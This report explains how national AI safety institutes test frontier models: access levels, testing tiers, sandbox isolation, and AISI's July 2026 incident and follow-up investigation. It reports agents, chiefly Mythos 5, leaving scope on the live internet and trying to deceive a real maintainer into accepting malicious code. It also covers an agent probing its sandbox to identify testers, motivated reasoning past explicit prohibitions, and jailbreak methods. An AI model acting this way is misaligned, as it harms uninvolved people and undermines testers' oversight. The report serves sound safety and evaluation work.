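# How national AI safety institutes test models: protocols, safety metrics and registries

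## National AI safety institutes and the tests they run

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Some are called safety or security institutes and others are called centres or offices, but this report refers to them all as institutes. They usually test a model by agreement with the company that built it, often before its public release, and they report their findings to that company and to their own government.

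The British and American governments announced the first two national AI safety institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper, explains why it was created. Companies were testing their own models, but to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security draw on sensitive knowledge that only a government holds. The government also doubted that it could make good policy without understanding the technology better. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity" and gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI.

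The founding paper also said that the institute would not be a regulator, would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for companies' decisions to release models. In October 2024, after several tests of unreleased models, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* added that the science of testing was too young to support certification. A test can show that a model is able to break into a computer, but a failed attempt shows only that the model did not succeed with the testers' prompts and tools in the time they had, and a determined criminal may have better tools and more time.

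The results are still useful because they show a developer which attacks get through, so it can strengthen its safeguards, the measures that prevent harmful use of a model, such as refusals and filters. They also give ministers early warning. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also lists national security partners and other governments as recipients of the findings.

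### The institutes and their changing names

The British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It conducts research and can advise developers, but does not make rules for them.

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The department gave a political reason for the change, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department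 Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*.

CAISI has since taken a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI", as far as the law allows (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text. On 12 October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the center as a partner under its new name. NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, sets out CAISI's mandate with "SI" in place of "AI" and lists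 among its news CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

The order defines super intelligence as the technologies that US law already calls artificial intelligence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. The center's new name therefore doesn't mean that it now studies only hypothetical machines smarter than people. Its tests from before October 2026 carry the name CAISI.

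CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses models from "adversary" countries, including for hidden backdoors, and represents the United States abroad in opposing, in the words of its mandate, "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

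The EU AI Office is the safety institute closest to a regulator, as it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Singapore placed its institute in a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Japan placed its own in a public agency for information technology. Neither institute makes binding rules.

All of these bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members share methods and have run some tests jointly. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership has changed slightly, as the encyclopedia article *Artificial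 intelligence safety institute* includes Germany and Italy, but not Kenya, among those whose leaders agreed to form the Network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name around December 2025. The earliest post to use the new name in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* is dated 12 February 2026.

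Within about a year, the British institute, the American one and the Network had all dropped the word "safety" from their names. How much their testing changed is less clear. In 2023 the British government planned to test for biased outputs and systemic discrimination as well as for weapons, cybercrime and loss of human control. None of the posts AISI lists since its renaming is mainly about discrimination, and a great many are about cyberattacks. But AISI still studies loss of control (in April 2026 it reported on whether models would sabotage AI safety research), persuasion and political information, so "security" in its name evidently covers more than cyberattacks and weapons.

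### One test from request to report

Suppose a developer has finished a model and plans to release it in six weeks. An institute wants to know how much the model would help someone break into a company's network. The steps below simplify AISI's practice as *Early lessons* describes it.

1. The institute asks for access. In Britain the developer grants it under a voluntary agreement that covers models before release, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports.

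2. The testers settle what they want to measure, which they call the construct: an ability, such as finding a way into a protected computer, or a tendency. They work back from a particular route to harm. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded sessions with such people.

3. They choose or write an evaluation, which is a set of tasks given to the model under a written procedure, with a rule for scoring. Part of it may be a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that other testers can reuse; an item is one question or task in it. Hacking tasks often take the form of "capture the flag", in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer.

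4. Engineers build the surroundings. A model that only answers questions cannot attack a network, so they make it into an agent, a model that works in a loop, choosing steps and using tools to reach a goal. The software that supplies the tools, the memory and the loop is the scaffold. The agent's commands take effect inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Isolation can fail or be incomplete: AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in 2026 after agents with internet access acted against real people, as it recounts in the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

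5. The testers then try to get the best out of the model by adjusting its prompts, tools and settings, a process that they call elicitation. They may also try to get round its safeguards, because a refusal hides whatever ability lies behind it. They do this on practice tasks and keep the real ones back. Tuning the set-up on the test tasks themselves would make the model look more capable than it is.

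6. The agent attempts the tasks. Each attempt at one task is a run, and since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, testers often make several. The software saves a transcript of every run, a full record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and results.

7. The testers score the runs, read transcripts and write the report. A captured flag is simple to score. For open-ended answers AISI uses an LLM judge, a second language model that grades against a rubric written by experts, and it calibrates the judge against human graders. The testers also need a baseline, either people doing the same tasks or earlier models, since a score of 40 per cent means little without one. The report goes to the developer and the government, and the decision to release stays with the developer.

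Testing has to fit the developer's schedule, so in 2024 AISI tested in tiers. The lightest tier consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying rise in ability, a second tier of one to two weeks adds manual elicitation, new forms of attack and some probing by experts. The third tier takes several weeks and adds full expert teams and, in some cases, trials with human participants.

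In the imagined case, six weeks would cover the first two tiers and perhaps the third, with little time left for the developer to fix anything. AISI called the scheme an ideal it was still working towards. It acknowledged that it did not know how well a light test predicts the result of a heavier one, which is a weakness because nothing triggers the second tier if the first misses a dangerous ability.

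### Four kinds of test

The imagined test was a capability test, which measures what a model can do. Much of the institutes' published work consists of such tests. For example, AISI has tested seven models on long attacks against two simulated networks, and has tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do without being told to. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the real target relies on. Mounting one takes some skill, but the finding concerns how often the model did so without permission.

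A third kind of test covers safeguards. Testers act as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's refusals and filters. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI has also examined protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data as a safeguard. It found that the filtering worked but might be undone by fine-tuning, which is further training by someone who has a copy of the model.

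The last kind of test measures how using a model affects what people do or believe. Some of these tests compare people who have an AI system with people who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search, to see whether the system improves their performance on a task that stands in for a harmful one. Others measure persuasion, and AISI published a large study of this in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Such trials are slow and need careful design, and AISI does not consider it practical to run them for every danger.

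The kind of test behind a headline result matters because different kinds need conflicting setups. Capability testers want the safeguards removed and the best scaffold available. Safeguard testers need the safeguards as the public will meet them. Propensity tests should present a situation that looks ordinary, with nothing in the prompt that pushes the model towards the bad behaviour. A refusal to write attack code counts as a success in a safeguards test, but in a capability test it may make an able model look weak.

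The value of these results depends on four things: the test environment, the metrics, the validation of the benchmarks and whether registries exist. An environment may leak, or may differ so much from real systems that success in it is weak evidence about them. A metric, the number that testers compute from their runs, may look more exact than it is. Validation means checking that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure and not, for instance, the model's memory of answers from its training data. A model registry is an official list of AI models or their developers, with required information about each. Registries matter because even a sound result is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which version of a model it belongs to, or which models nobody has tested.

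## Access to models, staff, computing and legal powers

To test a model, an institute needs access to it, people who know how to test it, computers, and an agreement with the developer about what the testers may do. The results can depend on how the developer supplies the model. A tester who can only type questions into the public product may conclude that a model is harmless when retraining it would show that it is harmful.

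### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, surveyed published test reports and classified the kinds of access that developers give outsiders. With black-box access, testers can question a model and read its answers but can't see its internal workings. Grey-box access lets them see or change some of those workings, for instance by fine-tuning the model on their own data. White-box access gives them access to all of the workings, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it processes a text) and the gradients (which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output). The table groups their findings by what an institute might request.

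| What the institute gets | Tests this makes possible | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, through its ordinary interface | Checks of the safeguards that users meet; baselines for later models | Nobody outside the company notices how the released product behaves |
| The model before release | A search for dangerous abilities while the developer can still act | The danger comes to light when the public already has the model |
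| A version with safeguards removed or switched off | Estimates of the most the model can do | Testers mistake a refusal for inability |
| The model's written reasoning | Telling a refusal or a weak effort from a real limit | Testers take a low score at face value |
| Fine-tuning and the probabilities behind each answer | Drawing out hidden abilities; measuring rare answers | Testers miss what ordinary prompts do not bring out |
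| The weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or full access to its internals | Attacks on the model's internal state; a search for backdoors and deliberate underperformance | Hidden behaviour escapes a test that sees only inputs and outputs |

In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asked for a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, alongside the version the public would get. It also wanted to be able to turn the safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, and talk regularly with the company's own testers, who know best which prompts and tools bring out a model's abilities.

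A language model chooses each piece of text from a list of candidates, each with a probability. Testers who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely a given answer is without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a hundred attempts on average. A tester who can only collect answers, and collects 100, has a 37 per cent chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of never seeing it. Calculating an answer's probability works best for short answers, because a long answer can say the same thing in many ways.

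As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside testers trying white-box access on a closed commercial model, though they relied on public information and companies may have given more access than they disclosed. The evidence that white-box access is useful comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. CAISI can therefore probably examine the open-weight Chinese models it assesses more deeply than the American models whose developers cooperate with it.

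### How long the testers get

Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code linked to the AI Act, accept that outside testers should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In practice, according to Charnock and colleagues, outside testers had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the United States, a government scheme set up in June 2026 provides for access up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026).

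A week is enough for the lightest of AISI's three tiers of testing and perhaps the start of the second. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. AISI therefore plans its experiments and drafts the report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model, but it is unclear how closely the proxy must resemble the final model. The same question arises with a longer window, because the developer may keep changing the model during the test and release a different version.

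### Agreements, legal powers and refusals

AISI has no power to demand a model, so its access depends on what developers agree to. The American arrangement also began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum promising the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can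 take part. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* notes that the government did not disclose the terms.

Four weeks later, President Trump signed the order that created the 30-day scheme, which is also voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the order encourages early access without requiring it and expressly disclaims any intent to create a licensing system. Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or name the participants. OpenAI chose to disclose that it had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

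Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models under Article 92 of the AI Act, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It may use this power when it cannot tell from a developer's documents whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. The power does not provide routine early access to every new model.

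The Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside testers in general "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues take the minimum to include model versions without safeguards and visible reasoning, and they regard fine-tuning and access to probabilities as the current state of the art. They think companies could already provide the latter without serious security risks. They accept that others may read the Code differently.

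If a developer refuses AISI access, it breaks no law, and AISI can test only what the public can use. A developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But an investigation takes time, and the model may be in wide use before the Commission imposes any penalty.

In the United States, developers face no formal penalty for refusing CAISI, but the government has other ways to delay or restrict a release. In 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in those decisions, although it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline. A developer that withheld its model from CAISI could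 therefore still face restrictions from officials who knew less about the model.

### Money, people and computers

CAISI received 10 million dollars for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the annual figure at about 15 million because it includes a government loan of another 10 million, spread over two years. In July 2026, Transformer estimated that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget. The ratios differ because the Associated Press counted only the 10 million, but both imply that AISI has roughly 80 to 90 million dollars a year.

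The difference may show in what the institutes find. Transformer observed that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. These documents are a poor measure of CAISI's work, though, because its findings from classified testing may never appear in them.

A bill before Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. Much of the difficulty is recruitment. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that people with the right skills could easily earn more in private companies. He hoped some would join the government for limited "tours of duty".

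How much computing an institute needs depends partly on whether the model it is testing is closed or open-weight. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the institute only has to provide the agent's tools, the sandbox and any target systems. If testers want to work on the internals of an open-weight model, they need somewhere to host it, and the largest models require supercomputer-scale computing.

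AISI has published much of its own solution in the AISI Engineering Playbook, a guide with links to open-source code for some of the parts. AISI divides the infrastructure into five layers:

- **Evaluate** is the framework in which researchers write, run and score tests, so that others can repeat them and compare models from different companies.
- **Isolate** covers the containment of agents under test, with stricter measures for riskier work.
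- **Connect** sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they call. It gives the institute a way to audit those calls and control their cost.
- **Run** is the researcher's working platform, with its machines, data and computing.
- **Scale** is for hosting and studying the largest open-weight models.

The testing framework, Inspect, has been open-source since May 2024 and comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR, another private evaluator, built its testing platform on it. Other government institutions also use it. AISI spent two years building its infrastructure, so a small institute can save a lot of engineering work by using Inspect, though it still has to find staff and negotiate access to models. Because so many testers rely on Inspect, a fault in how it scores a task could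 mislead several of them at once, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

### Keeping models and test material secure

An institute holds things that thieves and hostile governments would want. It keeps test questions about weapons and notes on how to get round safeguards, and it may have access to an unreleased model. A model that testers have fine-tuned to bring out harmful abilities may be riskier than the one the developer supplied.

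In 2024, the AI Security Institute described how it protected this material. It hired people to attack its systems regularly to find weaknesses. It grouped staff by role, kept a list of names for each group, and let people see only what their work required. It also gave a code name to each main AI company and each pre-release test, so that a stray message would reveal less to an outsider.

Developers have their own reasons to be cautious, especially about deeper access. Someone who can read a model's probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. A dishonest tester could use a version without safeguards to help plan a cyberattack. Testers who work with several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that ordinary precautions can deal with most of this, such as expiring accounts, logs of who opened which file,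 and reading rooms on the developer's premises. Developers can give even deep access without handing over the weights, by letting testers work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. The American order of June 2026 makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider threats, according to NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026).

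The institute also needs to keep its tests secret from the developer. If a company logs the test questions, it could learn the institute's method, and a later model might be trained on them. AISI has suggested that developers promise not to log its tests.

Technical methods could protect both sides. One is the secure enclave, a sealed computing environment in which a test can run without either party seeing the other's confidential material. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluations that keep data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods are not yet ready for routine use on the largest models. They need to handle large computations more efficiently, and enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

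### Can an institute be independent of the companies it tests?

An institute that needs a company's permission for its next test has a reason to be lenient in the current one. The company also decides which version of the model to supply and for how long. The Associated Press made a similar point about private evaluators, noting that large developers can limit their access and do without their services. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could also refuse a government body, though it would probably find that more awkward.

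The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that OpenAI was among the companies pressing officials in June 2026 to preserve CAISI's power. OpenAI also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. It may simply value competent testing, but an institute should be a little uneasy when a company it tests lobbies for the institute's budget. The companies' influence over the confidential American framework is less clear. tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, relaying Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had yet to see the details on the day officials were due to brief them. Both reports could be true if the final text differed from the draft.

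The argument for voluntary access is that a willing company may share more than a law could force it to. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of the filters that guard their models, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. A regulator can demand an interface but would struggle to make engineers speak frankly. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) also defended voluntary testing, citing as a precedent that developers have long submitted face-recognition software to NIST, which tests it and ranks it by accuracy.

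I find the precedent less reassuring than it first appears.

NIST's rankings help buyers choose between products, which gives developers a commercial reason to take part and customers a reason to ask about those that don't. Developers don't face that pressure when nobody has to publish the results or name the participants. Voluntary access has also given testers little time, with a week or less for the Claude models. It is hard to judge whether compulsory access would work better, because the Commission has had its power for only a few months. The two approaches can also be combined, with a law that guarantees minimum access and voluntary agreements that go beyond it.

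In the United States, the more immediate threat to CAISI's independence in 2026 came from the government. In April, the White House removed the institute's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department took down the announcement of that month's agreements, and in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI may not have stopped entirely, since its page lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in June. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there. By November, according to the Associated Press, CAISI had no permanent head and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

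Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could alter or mute inconvenient findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Brookings argued in 2025 that Congress should permanently establish the institute in law and staff it with nonpartisan experts. The bill now before Congress would write CAISI into law, making it harder for an administration to dismantle. Developers could still withhold their models, and officials could still ignore the institute's results.

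## How test environments are isolated, and how isolation failed in July 2026

When an institute tests an agent with its safeguards switched off, the agent runs commands on real machines, and a bad command can do serious damage. Testers therefore confine the commands to a sandbox. Software companies have long used sandboxes for programs they don't trust, but agents are harder to confine because testers can't know in advance which tools an agent will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue a goal that nobody set.

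AISI builds its sandboxes as extensions to its testing framework, Inspect, and released them to other testers in August 2025. Its accompanying post, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, explained that the products then available were too limited. Some could run an agent's Python code safely but blocked all access to files or the internet. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt the extensions.

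### The model in one place, its commands in another

Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox. Suppose the task is to find out why a program crashes. One step of the work goes like this:

1. Inspect sends the model the task and a record of everything so far. If the model is closed, this request normally goes to the developer's servers.
2. The model replies with text that includes a request to run a command, such as one that opens the program's error log.
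3. Inspect sends the command into the sandbox, where it runs.
4. Inspect collects the output, adds it to the record and queries the model again.

The loop continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit that the testers have set.

Because of this separation, the sandbox needs no connection to the developer. Testers can cut the sandbox off from every network and still test a model that runs in a remote data centre. Commands enter the sandbox only through Inspect, so testers can control them in one place. AISI acknowledged that a future agent might try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox, and was considering defences.

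The separation is less complete when the agent is a finished product whose scaffold runs inside the sandbox, because the testers then have to open a route from the sandbox to the model. A sandbox that keeps an agent's commands from doing damage can still reveal a lot about who is testing the agent. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, left the route to the model open, blocked other outside connections, and told the agent to learn all it could about its situation. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that OpenClaw identified AISI by name and worked out an employee's full name. A single request also gave it the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which it pieced together a history of AISI's research. The engineers tightened the sandbox after each round, but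 the agent repeatedly found another way to the same information.

### Separate settings for tools, host and network

AISI's guidance divides isolation into three kinds. Tooling isolation limits what the agent can do; it might be able to read files but not run code. Host isolation keeps the agent from breaking out of the sandbox into the machine that runs it (the host). Network isolation controls what the agent can reach from inside the sandbox, which may be nothing, a few chosen addresses or the whole internet. Strong isolation of one kind doesn't make up for weak isolation of another. An agent in a well-built sandbox with open internet access may be unable to reach the host but still able to attack someone else's website.

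Host isolation depends mainly on the kind of environment. A container packages a program with the files it needs but shares the host's kernel with the other containers on the machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices, so a flaw in it may let an agent out of its container. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host.

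The toolkit supports both kinds. Docker Compose runs one or more containers and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes manages larger clusters of containers, starting and stopping them as demand changes, so testers can imitate a more complicated system. Proxmox runs virtual machines, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends for high-risk tests. AISI also lists an extension for virtual machines rented from Amazon and one, by an outside developer, that controls individual commands and file operations. Institutes also test whether agents can escape their containers, and in March 2026 AISI introduced a benchmark that measures how well agents do this.

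### A coding task and a cyber task

The table gives one reasonable choice of settings for each of two invented tasks. In the first, an agent has to fix a bug in a small program. In the second, it has to break into a simulated company network and find a hidden piece of text.

| | Fixing a bug | Breaking into a simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Editing files and running the program's tests | A full command line with attack tools |
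| Host | One container | Virtual machines on hardware that holds nothing else of value |
| Network | None; testers install the necessary libraries beforehand | The simulated network, plus a local store of approved tools |
| Cost in realism | The agent can't look up documentation or install a library the testers forgot | The agent can't search for a new tool or rent a server, as a real attacker could |
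| Cost in speed | Small; a container starts in seconds | Larger; every run needs a fresh copy of the network |
| Cost in money | Low, and mostly staff time | High, in computing and in staff time |

Suppose the simulated company has ten machines with 4 gigabytes of memory each. Twenty simultaneous runs of the cyber task then need 800 gigabytes, while twenty coding containers with 2 gigabytes each need 40. Virtual machines would cost more for the coding task, and the danger they protect against is small if the agent has few tools and no network. Containers would be cheaper for the cyber task but riskier, because the agent's job is to find and exploit flaws, and the shared kernel may have some.

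The loss of realism can distort the score. If the coding agent fails because a library is missing, the result looks like a lack of skill. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping a local copy of a public software library, but they have to keep it up to date.

For the cyber task, testers could also limit the agent to a list of permitted internet addresses. This works well for a site that only offers downloads. It works less well for GitHub, where programmers publish and discuss code, because an agent that can fetch a tool there may also be able to post messages and propose changes to other people's software. Testers would also need to control what the agent does on such a site.

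At AISI, the person accountable for a test's risks and the test's technical lead make these decisions case by case. This works only if someone reconsiders the decisions when the models improve.

### The incident of 25 to 28 July 2026

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated computer network, with an existing one. It tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs. The models ran as agents in virtual machines, but AISI deliberately gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block help with hacking.

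AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In these runs, agents used real online services outside the range. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive real people into accepting malicious code in a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided thanks to people's vigilance.

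Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were by Mythos 5. That is 21 per cent of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

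AISI's security team noticed the isolation failure on the morning of 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. By then, some of the activity may have been going on for up to three days.

No agent escaped from the sandbox. AISI found that none had tried to, and that none had attacked the institute's own systems. In the toolkit's terms, host isolation held, and AISI had chosen not to isolate the network. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was most surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network sandboxing.

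AISI says in its defence that open internet access and disabled filters were common in tests of this kind. That is probably true, but AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and its toolkit had included network isolation as a separate setting for almost a year. The agents it had equipped to attack computers therefore had the most freedom online. AISI admits that it had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

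Developers and a contractor reported similar incidents that summer. OpenAI found that its models had exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. Anthropic traced four incidents to one partner's wrongly connected tests. OpenAI (2026) described a test by the contractor Irregular in which a model attacked a real website.

### The causes AISI names

The agents were trying to complete the task they had been given. AISI names four conditions that turned this into action against outsiders.

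The internet was open. AISI had meant the agents to use it for downloading tools and hadn't expected them to use it against people.

Some of the tasks were misconfigured. In some runs, the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the range without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

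Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI's general system monitoring detected the traffic afterwards and raised the alarm.

According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of bounds. But it set no limits on how the agents could use the internet and did not prohibit deceiving people. AISI had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models that developers had trained to behave well.

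Internet access was the most important of these causes. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, so a closed network would have prevented them all, whatever the agents had concluded about the task. Live monitoring could have ended the incident sooner but might have missed the first steps. Clearer prompts and solvable tasks would have made the behaviour less likely, though nobody could have known in July by how much.

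### The pause and the changes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. On 1 October, it announced that it had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's authority on computer security.

- **Internet access.** AISI had undertaken to build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges. Testers now have to justify internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests.
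- **Live monitoring.** The plan was for monitoring that follows a run as it happens and can flag or block an action outside the agent's remit.
- **Test design.** AISI had promised to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit and to limit in advance what it could then do. It also planned extra checks that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

The pause had lasted about two months, during which the British government went without some of the tests it most wanted. AISI called the work done by then a first phase and said that it could resume most of its evaluations, which implies that some were still on hold.

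AISI was also checking whether it had missed earlier incidents. It had already scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### The analysis of 23 October

The changes of 1 October rest on the view that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. AISI (2026) stated this view explicitly in its 23 October analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. The analysis is also relevant to an easier remedy, telling the model more clearly what it must not do.

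Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI describe the experiments in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took the most serious run and cut off the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They condensed the record into a summary, as agents routinely do in long tasks to save space, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of Mythos 5's commands, so nothing the model did could reach anyone.

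The researchers also questioned the model directly. With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

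A written prohibition therefore makes a large difference but can't be the only barrier. The experiment may understate its effect in practice, because the prohibition was a line in the model's own summary. Testers normally put such rules in the prompt, where a model may give them more weight.

The model's written reasoning partly explains its behavior. Mythos 5 often described the maintainer as a simulated character on weak evidence. It took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers keep such files too. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. In many other samples, its reasoning did not mention possible harm.

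It is harder to judge whether this behaviour is specific to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that five of the six other models they compared also frequently attacked in situations where those models, when asked, said that the attack would harm real people. Anthropic found a sharper difference in its own replays. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them and three other models in 0 to 13 per cent. The results may differ partly because AISI's replays began when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, so the other models started from a plan that was already well advanced.

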